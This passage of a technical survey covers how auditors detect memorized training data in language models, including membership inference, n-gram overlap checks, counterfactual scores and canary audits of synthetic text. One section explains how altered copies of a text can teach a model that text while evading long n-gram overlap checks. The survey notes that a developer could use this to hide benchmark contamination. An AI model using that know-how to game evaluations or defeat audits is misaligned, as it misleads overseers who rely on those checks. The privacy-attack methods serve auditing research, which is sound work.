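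They also altered a few tokens in texts from the training data. The attacks then classified these texts as non-members, often with higher confidence than real non-members. Membership attacks can therefore miss lightly edited copies, just as long n-gram matching does.

Some papers had reported much better results, but often because their members and non-members came from different periods. In the WikiMIA dataset, the members are Wikipedia articles written before 2017, and the non-members are articles written after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words, without access to a language model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. Checking only whether an article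 mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%.

Das and colleagues outperformed the published attacks on all eight datasets they examined. Even texts from one month apart differed. Scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a marker for a particular conference. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found strong differences between members and non-members in all six datasets it checked. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tested attacks on two sets of Wikipedia articles that were both absent from the training data, one from the same period as that data and one from after 2023. The attacks still separated the two sets. An auditor who relied on such an attack could accuse a developer of using a document merely because it was old.

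Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, avoided this problem by attacking a copy of a model saved partway through training. The copy had been trained on the data before that point but not the data after it, and because the order was random, the two sets did not differ systematically. None of the six attacks they tried on Pythia models had an AUC significantly above 0.5. The margin of error was about ±0.025, so they could have missed a very weak effect, and they did not test attacks that use a separate reference model.

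Other recent results are slightly better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, using members and non-members matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, which two attacks reached. One of them compares the probability of a text with how well an ordinary file-compression program shrinks it. This attack averaged 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on data from a later stage of training, mainly because the later stage included school mathematics problems that were much easier to detect. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the non-members shared only about 5% of their 13-grams with the training data, and Duan and colleagues had found that non-members with little overlap are easier to tell from members. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by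 up to 0.42.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) proposes another attack, with an average AUC of 0.60 on texts from the Pile. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 16.4% of the members, about three times as many as guessing would.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested how well an attacker with a great deal of computing power could infer membership. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of the same collections. For any text, they could then compare models trained on it with models that were not, and see which group the target model resembled. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to their size.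 For one model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

They also tried to extract the 1,000 texts with the highest membership inference scores. Of these, 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. None could be extracted in practice, since even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An auditor who sampled from this model and measured overlap would have found nothing, although the weights held enough information to identify training texts clearly better than chance.

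### Fine-tuned models leak more

Fine-tuning usually involves far less data than pretraining and several passes over it, so each text can leave a stronger trace in the model. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to recognize this trace from models fine-tuned on ordinary prose. It then distinguished code used in fine-tuning from other code with an AUC of 0.865, which suggests that the trace is similar across very different kinds of text.

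The method of fine-tuning strongly affects how much of the training data an attack can identify. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles. When they updated all the weights, their attack identified 82.6% of the training articles at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, it identified 1.5%, barely more than guessing would. For Llama 2, a much larger model, switching to LoRA reduced the rate from 99.0% to 17.6%. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a reassuring result for one model applies to another just because both were trained on the same data.

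### Overlap as a membership attack

Overlap is more useful when an auditor measures it over many samples and compares texts from the training data with texts outside it. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, built an attack that needs only a model's written output. They gave the model the first half of a text and sampled 50 continuations, or 100 for passages from books. For each continuation, they calculated the share of the true second half covered by word sequences that also appeared in the continuation. They then combined these shares into one score, for instance the average or the maximum. The maximum suits a text that the model reproduces only occasionally.

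The attack improved with more samples from the model. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on a dataset of passages from famous books and newly published ones. The model was a version of GPT-3.5 that does not provide the probabilities other attacks need. But the new books all date from 2023 or later, and Das and colleagues had reached an AUC of 0.914 on the same dataset without using a language model. The result therefore does not prove that the attack detects membership.

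Because of the problem with dates, Hallinan and colleagues built a harder test from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. On GPT-4, the attack's AUC fell from 0.84 on an easier set of unrelated articles to 0.57 on the harder set. Its best result on the harder set was 0.64, on the largest LLaMA model, and it slightly outperformed attacks that use the model's probabilities. Overlap measured by repeated sampling is therefore some evidence of membership, but on this test a low score would still be weak evidence of whether any single text was in the training data.

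The researchers take the weaker results on recent models such as GPT-4o as a sign of better privacy protection. The results could equally mean that the attack works less well on models trained to chat, which may not continue a document in its original style.

### Personal data and cues in the prompt

An extraction test can also give false positives. If a prompt contains the name Maria Silva and the model completes her e-mail address as maria.silva@gmail.com, the model may have memorized the address or guessed it from the usual format. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the prompt reveals about the target string. Their cue score, in its basic form, is the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the target, divided by the length of the target. They tested three multilingual models on e-mail addresses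 and phone numbers in 32 languages, all from the models' public training data.

Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the e-mail addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average cue score was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the others. The model completed almost none of the addresses with a cue score below 0.5. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by a digit or two.

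Prompts that supplied details such as a person's name, without the original context, worked even less well, recovering e-mail addresses at most 0.06% of the time. About 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, typically made from the person's name. When the cues were strong, the models also completed addresses that were not in their training data. This control is good evidence that much of the apparent leakage was guesswork.

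The result is weaker evidence that the models had memorized little. Luo and colleagues counted a success only if greedy decoding produced the item, and Hayes and colleagues had shown with the Enron e-mails how much memorized text greedy decoding can miss. Luo and colleagues also examined probabilities, which rose with the cue score in much the same way for training data and unseen data. Eight membership attacks had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60. The researchers counted any AUC below 0.5 as the same distance above it, so even random guessing would have scored slightly over 0.5.

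The researchers also asked the models for lists of personal details without naming anyone. Success rates were below 1%, which they call negligible leakage, but the largest model's output still contained 2,074 real phone numbers. Many of these may be public, since some of the output was generic contact information, but the low rate does not protect anyone whose private number was among them. The study covers only pretraining data, so it does not measure leakage from a model that a hospital or bank has fine-tuned on its own records.

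### When an attack finds nothing

An attack gives only a lower bound on what the model leaks, because a better attack may recover more. An attack that recovers nothing therefore doesn't rule out leakage.

A failed extraction test limits how often that attack can be expected to succeed. If 1,000 samples from one prompt never contain the text, an auditor can be 95% confident that the chance per sample is below about 0.3%. That may not be low enough. A text with a 0.1% chance per sample would be absent from all 1,000 samples 37% of the time, yet it would appear about 1,000 times if users sent the same prompt a million times. The limit also applies only to that prompt and decoding method. A different prefix, or a request to translate the text, could succeed much more often.

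Membership attacks have the same weakness. On the GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the best earlier attack identified 17.5% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, about a quarter as many as Ilić and colleagues did. An audit that used only the earlier attack would have missed most of the leakage. To estimate how much an attack is likely to miss, an auditor needs texts known to have left a trace, such as artificial records planted in the training data.

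## Comparing models trained with and without the text

An auditor who can train models can test for memorization more directly than with an attack, by training one model with the text and another without it and comparing how well each predicts the text. This counterfactual test can reveal a memorized text that the model would almost never write, and it discounts text that the model could have predicted without training on it. The main difficulty is deciding what to leave out of the second model's training data, which often contains near-copies of the text.

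### Counterfactual memorization

The idea comes from Vitaly Feldman's work on classifiers, which are models that attach labels to examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model predicts it after training on the example but would be unlikely to predict it otherwise. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied this to whole documents. For a text x,

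mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Performance here is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct, given the true preceding text. A score of 0.4 therefore means training on the text raised this share by 40 percentage points.

Training two models whose data differ by one text can give an unreliable measurement of the score. Two training runs differ by chance even on the same data, and this noise can be larger than the effect of one text among millions. The auditor would also need to train a new pair of models for every text.

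Training many models on random subsets of the data solves both problems. Some models will have seen any given text and others will not, so the auditor can score each text by comparing the two groups, without training more models. For each of three collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. If accuracy on a text varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two single models has a standard error of 0.14, while the difference between averages over 100 and 300 models has a standard error of about 0.012. Feldman and Zhang report in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) that such estimates are essentially as accurate as removing one example at a time.

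The table gives invented figures for a rare text and a common one.

| | Note about a patient | Standard stock-market notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of models trained with the text | 75% | 97% |
| Accuracy of models trained without it | 30% | 95% |
| Counterfactual score | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the output starts with eight correct tokens | 10% | 78% |

The last row assumes that errors are independent, so the chances are 0.75^8 for the note and 0.97^8 for the notice. An auditor looking for a shared 8-gram at the start of the output would usually flag the notice but not the note, even though the models learned far more from the note.

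The real scores follow a similar pattern. A news report written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and an article about a student's suspension scored 0.28. Two notices about new stock options that differed mainly in the company, dates and prices each scored about 0.036. Among about 38,000 documents with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). Extraction tests usually give the opposite result, because models reproduce repeated text more readily.

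A low counterfactual score doesn't prove that a model won't reproduce private information either. If 50 documents contain the same private phone number, a model trained without one of them can still learn the number from the other 49. Every document then scores close to zero, even though the model may output the number. Very difficult texts also score low, because even models trained on them don't learn to predict them.

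The experiment also differed from normal pretraining in that the models had only about 112 million parameters and went through their data 60 times. Their accuracy on new text began to fall after about five passes, as they fitted their training documents more closely. Models trained without a text can therefore get worse at predicting it, which widens the gap between them and the models trained with it, even if the latter have learned nothing more about the text.

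Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, on the text with the lowest loss that a model trained without the text reaches at any point in training. Suppose a model trained with the text has a loss of 0.5 on it, while the loss of a model trained without it falls to 0.7 and later rises to 1.0. The ordinary counterfactual score divides the difference between the two models' losses by the loss without the text, which gives (1.0 − 0.5) ÷ 1.0, or 50%. The stricter score replaces 1.0 with the lowest loss, 0.7, which gives (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.7, or 29%.

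Zhang and colleagues also measured how training on one document affects predictions of another. In one case, two websites had published slightly different reports of the same ice hockey game. Training on one report raised accuracy on that report by 14.4 percentage points and on the other by 6.7. With these small models, strong effects usually occurred between documents that shared long passages, but the researchers suspected that larger models would also show strong effects between documents that share only their meaning.

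### Deleting a text and training again

Liu and colleagues tested whether removing matching n-grams removes what a model knows about a text. They trained models with about 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences. After they deleted sequences from the training data and retrained, the model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

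Next, they slid a 50-token window over the training data and deleted every window that shared an n-gram with one of these sequences. They did this for four values of n and each time trained a new model on the remaining data. The table gives the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

| Shared run that led to deletion | Training data kept | Deleted sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40% |
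| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

The share was similar for larger and smaller models. The strictest filter deleted almost a third of the data, so the last drop may partly reflect the loss of other useful text.

Near-duplicates explain many of the sequences the model still completed after the researchers deleted exact matches from the training data. A copy with one different comma, or a quotation that breaks off after 45 tokens, doesn't match all 50 tokens and so stays in the data. For example, the model still completed a sequence from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the remaining data included a page that quoted it with an ellipsis in the middle. The researchers checked only a few randomly chosen sequences because the search took a lot of computation, but they found near-duplicates of every one.

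Other completions came from templates and simple patterns. A genealogy website used the same sentences for every surname, so the model could copy the name from the prompt and fill in the rest. Under the strictest filter, most of the remaining examples were sequences such as the ten times table, the alphabet or a list of US states. One was a list of presidents, which the model continued with the next two names and their years in office.

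Whether these cases are leakage depends on where the information came from.

| What the model completed | Source of the information | Is it leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| The Sixth Amendment | Slightly different copies of the same passage | Yes, though the text is public |
| A page about one surname | Other pages with the same template | The template leaks, but nothing specific to that page does |
| A list of presidents | Facts stated in many documents | No, this is general knowledge |
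| The ten times table | A pattern the model can continue | No, this is generalization |

Liu and colleagues checked whether a model trained on different data completed the same sequences. It completed more of the sequences that had survived stricter filters, as a proportion, which suggests that generalization accounted for more of them. The check is imperfect because the other model's data may have contained the same quotations and templates. Still, they found no case of what they call creative generalization, in which a model writes a long, distinctive passage without similar text or an obvious pattern to work from.

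For an auditor, the 40% mostly measures how much an exact-match filter leaves behind. A developer who deletes a work at its owner's request, retrains the model and reports no exact matches may still have a model that reproduces parts of the work.

### Teaching a text without its n-grams

Liu and colleagues then tried to exploit this weakness. They chose three recent texts of about 250 tokens each: an excerpt from a newspaper article, a social media post and part of a company blog post. The texts were too new to be in the training data of Gemma 2 and very unlikely to be in that of Qwen 2.5, the two model families they used. They fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 altered versions of each text and then tested whether the models could complete the original.

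They altered the texts in three ways:

- They cut the text into overlapping chunks and surrounded each chunk with random tokens.
- They replaced tokens at different positions in each version, often enough to break up long matches.
- They randomly switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes how the tokenizer splits the words.

Most models failed with chunks of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with chunks of 100. Replacing tokens worked very well. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed one of the texts word for word after training on versions in which half of the tokens were random. This is possible because, across 1,000 such versions, the correct token still appears at any given position about 500 times, while the random replacements differ from one version to the next. Changing the case also usually worked, and larger models generally did better with all three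 methods.

These completions are clearly leakage, because the models learned the texts from material made out of them, even though a search for long n-grams could find nothing. A dishonest developer could use the same methods to train on benchmark questions and report no overlap. But some of these methods are easy to detect. An overlap check that first converts everything to lower case, as OpenAI's did for GPT-3, would find the copies with altered capitals, and anyone who read the data would notice random tokens in the middle of sentences.

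### How much an inexact copy contributes

Ordinary training data also contain many unintentional altered copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such copies add to memorization. They created artificial 100-token passages and flipped a coin for each one to decide whether to add it, together with altered copies, to a model's training data. After further training, they used AUC to measure how well membership inference separated the added passages from the others. They then found how many exact copies would have produced the same AUC.

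The result is a weight for each altered copy, where 1 means it contributes as much as an exact copy and 0 means it contributes nothing. The researchers tested four models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. Copies with 10 of their 100 tokens replaced had weights of 0.60 to 0.65, so two of them together contributed more than one exact copy did. Copies with half of their tokens replaced still had weights of 0.13 to 0.19.

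Ten replacements at regular intervals would leave no 10-gram intact, so a search for 10-grams would not find such a copy. The main experiment replaced tokens at random positions, but choosing the positions in other ways made little difference. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens gave a weight of 0.83. Inserting one between every pair of neighbouring tokens gave 0.21, even though this left no two original tokens side by side.

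Paraphrases contributed less. Those written by three other language models had weights of 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34, with higher weights for the sets that shared more 4-grams with the originals. Copies with 15% of their tokens replaced at random contributed more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements often made nonsense of the text. Memorization in these models therefore depended mostly on shared words rather than shared meaning. This may not hold for the largest models, which Shilov and colleagues did not test and which may rely more on meaning.

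They also searched for altered copies in SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 more copies within 14 edits, close enough to have a weight of at least 0.6. Together, those altered copies would contribute at least as much as 2,400 exact copies, more than twice what the actual exact copies contribute. Most text is repeated far less often, and the researchers extrapolated the counts from 5% of the collection. Still, the result shows that deleting exact copies of a heavily repeated passage can leave most of its contribution in place.

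### Records with siblings

The same problem affects tests for a single record. A news agency's report may appear on dozens of websites with different headlines and small cuts, and a hospital may hold several notes about the same visit. If an auditor removes one such record and retrains the model, the model still learns most of its content from the others.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, separated the effect of a record from that of its near-duplicates, or siblings, by comparing models trained on neither, only the record, only the siblings, or both. They fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia 2.8B on different selections from 200 families of similar news articles. They set the threshold of a membership inference attack so that it would wrongly flag 1% of records when the model had seen neither the record nor its siblings.

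When the siblings were present, the attack flagged 99.7% of the absent records as members. It flagged articles without siblings at close to the intended rate. If a tenth of the absent records had siblings in the data, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%.

The researchers then removed near-duplicates, deleting articles whose sets of 5-grams had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, and retrained the model. The less similar siblings that remained still caused false-positive rates of 92% to 99%, at a threshold meant to give 5%. An auditor can correct for siblings by including them in the comparison models, but has to find enough of them. In one test with eight siblings, including two left a false-positive rate of 19%, and including four lowered it to 6%.

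Removing one record still has a measurable effect on a language model, since the AUC for detecting the record was 0.87 without siblings and 0.75 with them. But that effect is a poor measure of how much of the content the model would retain, because the siblings alone were detectable with an AUC of 0.98. In classification, by contrast, the siblings made the exact record almost undetectable.

Siblings that were only paraphrases raised the false-positive rate from the intended 5% to 10%, which fits Shilov and colleagues' finding that shared wording matters most. But paraphrases had a much clearer effect in another experiment with more intensive fine-tuning. An auditor testing whether a model has memorized someone's medical history should therefore remove every record containing it, including paraphrases, and compare the results.

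### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Researchers can afford hundreds of training runs for small models but not for the largest ones. Some narrower questions take less training to answer. Auditors can compare synthetic data with real records that were not in the generator's training data, and researchers can fine-tune a model on duplicates of benchmark questions to see how much its score rises. Without hundreds of runs, researchers estimate how much of a particular text a model has memorized mainly by using a reference model, a pair of models trained on different halves of the data, or a comparison of prompts within a single model.

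There is no need to train a reference model if a suitable one already exists. As in membership inference, the usual choice for a fine-tuned model is the version from before fine-tuning, provided it has not seen the text or a close copy. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) used this earlier version as a simple control when they fine-tuned models on a million sequences at a time. They counted a sequence as memorized only if the fine-tuned model completed it exactly and the original model did not. For Pythia 1.4B, the share of sequences counted as memorized ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for e-mails.

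This control shows that fine-tuning caused the change but not which text did, since a template shared by many of the new documents could have the same effect. Borkar and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorize, using measurements from the original model and the results of one earlier fine-tuning run. The 1% of web sequences that it ranked as most at risk included more than 90% of those the models later memorized. For chatbot conversations, the top 1% included less than 10%. Because the classifier learned from exact matches under greedy decoding, it may also overlook memorized texts that such a test misses.

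Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, instead train a reference model for the purpose. They split the data at random into two halves and train one model on each half in the same way. For every token in a text from the first half, they compute

advantage = log P(token | model trained on the first half) − log P(token | model trained on the second half)

This is the reference-model score from membership inference, calculated for each token, so phrases common in both halves score close to zero and a diagnosis that occurs only in the first half scores higher. Averaged over the training text, the expected advantage equals the difference between the model's loss on new text and its loss on its training text, a gap developers already monitor.

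In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on medical cases, each with an invented patient identifier, then tested whether the models could give the diagnosis from the identifier alone. A correct answer could come from memory but might be only one or two words long, too short for an 8-gram check. Across their experiments, memorization kept increasing after the models stopped improving on new text, and levelled off only after roughly ten times as much training.

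The method needs two training runs, each on half the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 400 runs for each collection. But it assumes that the sensitive information is in only one half. If a record has three siblings and the split is random, at least one of them lands in the other half seven times out of eight. Both models then learn the shared content, and the advantage shrinks even though both have memorized it. An auditor who can find the siblings can prevent this by keeping them in the same half.

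A single pair of models also gives a noisy result for any one text, which is why Zhang and colleagues trained hundreds of models. The estimate is more reliable when averaged over many texts. It may also be too high for a model trained on all the data, since Zhang and colleagues found that models memorize more when trained on less data.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used the advantage to reduce memorization, which was possible because training software can calculate how each weight affects it. They penalized the model whenever a token's advantage exceeded a set limit. If every token in a ten-token secret stays within a limit of 0.1, the model gives the secret at most e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7, times the probability that the reference model does. This is reassuring only if the reference model has not learned the secret too.

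The cheapest method needs no second model. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare the probability of a passage after its own prefix with its average probability after random prefixes from the training data:

ratio = P(suffix | its own prefix) ÷ average P(suffix | random prefix)

Suppose a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" half the time. If the name's average probability after other prefixes is 10%, the ratio of the two probabilities is only 5, and the name is probably just common. For a rare name with an average of 0.001%, the ratio would be 50,000.

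To test the method, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 Wikipedia passages that each ended in a name. For each passage, they retrained a small model on data that omitted the passage but kept the name everywhere else it occurred. Their metric had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual score, which is useful but fairly loose agreement. Fifty cases are also too few to show how well the metric works on other kinds of text. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under an extraction test were common enough to fail their criterion.

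The method assumes that changing the prefix is a good substitute for removing the text from the training data, which is not always true. After "1, 2, 3, 4", a model gives "5, 6, 7, 8" a much higher probability than it does after a random prefix, so the ratio is high even though the model is only counting. Many of the sequences that survived the strictest filter in the deletion experiment were of this kind. The ratio can also be low for memorized text, such as a slogan memorized so thoroughly that the model often writes it after unrelated text.

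The full criterion also requires the passage to have a high probability given its prefix. This saves computation, but it excludes texts that left a clear trace in the weights but that the model would hardly ever write. Tiwari and colleagues present the metric as a way for an auditor with access to the model's probabilities to check known passages, not as a limit on what an attacker could extract.

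## Auditing synthetic text with planted records

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its patients' notes, has the model write thousands of new notes and publishes only the new ones. The hospital searches them for long n-grams from the real notes, finds only stock phrases and announces that the model copied no record. An outsider cannot prompt the model or read its probabilities, which rules out most of the attacks described so far. But the published notes may still differ slightly from those the model would have written without a particular patient's record.

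An auditor can plant artificial records, called canaries, in the training data before fine-tuning starts. The simplest method is to search the output for the canaries, but this misses any canary that influences the output without reappearing in it. A more sensitive method compares canaries that were in the training data with canaries that were not.

### How a canary audit works

1. The auditor writes a set of canaries in the same format as the real records.
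2. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to plant it.
3. The owner fine-tunes the model on the real records and the planted canaries, then generates the synthetic text in the usual way.
4. The auditor gives every canary, planted or not, a score for how much the synthetic text suggests that the model trained on it.
5. The auditor measures how well the scores separate the two groups, for example by AUC.

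Using a coin flip to choose which canaries to plant avoids a flaw in many membership tests on pretraining data, where members and non-members came from different periods. Here the two groups differ only by chance, so an AUC clearly above 0.5 must come from the planting. The audit is a counterfactual test of the whole process from training to release. One training run can be enough because the auditor averages over many canaries instead of many models.

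The auditor also knows which canaries were in the data, so they can measure how many of them an overlap check would flag. Reports of low overlap usually lack this measure of the check's sensitivity.

Canaries can be random tokens, real records the owner held back, or text written by another model. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, used realistic medical records, each listing one invented medicine, such as "Mabsartinib". Such a name is too short for an n-gram check to find. Software that removes names and addresses left the invented medicines in place, so it gave little protection when the researchers fine-tuned models on the cleaned records.

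### Traces that a copying check misses

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) ran a canary audit on Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned it with LoRA for one pass over each of two datasets: SST-2, with 43,296 movie review excerpts labelled positive or negative, and AG News, with 120,000 news articles labelled by topic. They then prompted the model with these labels and generated as many synthetic records as there were real ones. The synthetic text was good enough to be useful. A classifier trained on the synthetic reviews labelled real reviews correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

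For each fine-tuned model, they used 1,000 canaries, usually 50 words long, and planted about half of them. They repeated each planted canary 12 times in the first experiments. They also trained four reference models, with each canary in the training data of exactly two.

They then compared an attacker who can read the model's probabilities with one who has only the synthetic text. The second attacker had three methods. One used counts of word pairs, or 2-grams. The other two looked for the 25 synthetic records most similar to the canary, one by wording (Jaccard similarity) and the other by meaning (embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content). The table gives the AUCs.

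| Canaries | Attack on the model | 2-grams in the text | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real movie reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Unusual text, planted among the reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| Real news articles | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| Unusual text, planted among the news | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

The attacks on the model were much stronger, but the 2-gram attack on the text alone still did clearly better than guessing. With canaries designed for this attack and repeated 16 times, its AUC was 0.760 on the movie reviews and 0.716 on the news. When it could wrongly flag only 1% of the unplanted canaries, it caught at most about 10% of the planted ones, so an outsider could identify only a few with confidence. At the same false-positive rate, the attack on the model caught 97% of the unusual canaries planted among the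 reviews.

For the canaries that gave the AUC of 0.760, Meeus and colleagues also counted how many of each canary's n-grams occurred anywhere in the synthetic text from the four reference models, which averaged about 685,000 words per model.

| Length of n-gram | Number in a 50-word canary | Found in the text, canary planted | Found in the text, canary not planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 50 | 46.0 | 45.1 |
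| 2 words | 49 | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| 4 words | 47 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 words | 43 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The median count of a canary's 4-grams in the synthetic text was zero, whether or not the canary was in the training data. For 8-grams, even the average counts in the two cases were the same to one decimal place.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for an 8-gram check. If canaries share about 0.1 8-grams with the text on average, at least 85% of them share none, even allowing for rounding. This holds both for canaries in the training data and for those left out, so the ratio of the two groups' probabilities of a clean result must lie between 0.85 and 1.18. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence about whether a canary was in the training data, even though the 2-gram attack could often detect this from the same kind of text.

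### How word pairs reveal a canary

The 2-gram attack builds a very simple language model from the synthetic text. It estimates the probability of each word from the word before it:

P(word | previous word) = (count of the pair + 1) ÷ (count of the previous word + V)

Here V is the number of different words in the synthetic text, and adding 1 keeps the probability of an unseen pair above zero. Multiplying these probabilities for all the consecutive word pairs in a canary gives the probability of the whole canary.

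Suppose planting a canary makes ten of its 49 word pairs occur twice in the synthetic text instead of once. Each of these pairs becomes about 1.5 times as probable, so the canary becomes about 1.5^10, or 58, times as probable. The ten pairs may be scattered across ten unrelated reviews, in which case a copying check would find no long match. A list of shared 2-grams would also be unchanged, because each pair already occurred once.

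Meeus and colleagues divide each canary's probability by its average probability under 2-gram models built from the reference models' output, to avoid flagging canaries that are merely predictable. This correction and the pair counts probably account for much of the attack's success. Planted canaries shared only 1.6 more 2-grams with the text than unplanted ones did, and the standard deviation across canaries was more than 5. If the counts are normally distributed, counting shared 2-grams would give an AUC of only about 0.58.

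Longer n-grams made the attack less effective. With unusual canaries planted among the movie reviews, the AUC was 0.616 for 2-grams, 0.581 for 3-grams and 0.530 for 4-grams. A long match is stronger evidence of copying than a short one, but too few long matches occurred here to reveal most of the canaries.

The canary that the attack identified most confidently was a movie review that ran into leftover web text. Its longest match with the synthetic text was 52 of its 296 characters and included the phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice in a row. The repeated phrase is eight words long, so an 8-gram search would find it but a 10-gram search would not. The phrase did not occur in any reference model's output, and the 2-gram model gave the canary roughly ten trillion times its probability under the reference models. Even so, anyone checking the match by hand would probably dismiss it as boilerplate.

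Two of those reference models had also trained on this canary, and their output showed no sign of it. A record can therefore leave a detectable trace in one training run but not in another, so an audit that finds no trace in one release does not rule out a trace in another release made from the same records.

### Why the best canaries for a model are poor for its output

Auditors who attack a model directly usually choose very unusual canaries. A model cannot predict such text from general knowledge, so training on it leaves a distinctive trace. Perplexity is a common measure of how unusual a text is to a model. A perplexity of 250 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 250 equally likely ones. In the experiments of Meeus and colleagues, the attack on the model kept improving as the canaries' perplexity rose to about 100,000, the level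 of random tokens.

The attack on the synthetic text improved at first, then declined until it was little better than guessing. The prompts asked for ordinary reviews and news. A random string has almost no chance of affecting such text, because the model would have to start writing something like the string before having memorized it could make a difference. An auditor who planted only random strings could find that the model had memorized all of them, see no trace of them in the output, and wrongly conclude that ordinary records were safe too.

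Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries that begin with words from a real record and continue with unusual text. The model might write the ordinary opening anyway, and the unusual ending gives it something specific to memorize. They kept the overall perplexity at 31 and varied the length of the opening.

| Words taken from a real record | AUC, movie reviews | AUC, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.692 |
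| 10 | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| 20 | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 30 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| All | 0.741 | 0.676 |

The mixed canaries gave the best AUC on both datasets, but the evidence for them is modest. With about 500 canaries in each group, a difference as small as 0.760 versus 0.741 could easily be due to chance, and the news results do not rise steadily with the length of the opening. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best canaries were fully real for the reviews and fully artificial for the news. The comparison with random strings is much clearer and matters more to an auditor, because it shows that canaries should resemble the text the owner plans to release.

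### Training a second model on the release

A 2-gram model uses only pairs of neighbouring words. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a full language model. They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for one pass over about 466,000 e-mails from the Enron collection. They planted 3,000 canaries in the training data, kept another 3,000 out as controls, and had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 synthetic e-mails. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on the synthetic e-mails and attacked this second model.

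A canary may slightly change the words and topics of many synthetic e-mails, and the second model may combine these small changes in its weights. The researchers compare this with experiments in which one model picked up another's preferences from training on its apparently unrelated output. An outsider could carry out the attack with only the published text, the original Gemma model and the computing power to fine-tune it. The attack needs no reference models, but training the second model took as much computation as fine-tuning the first.

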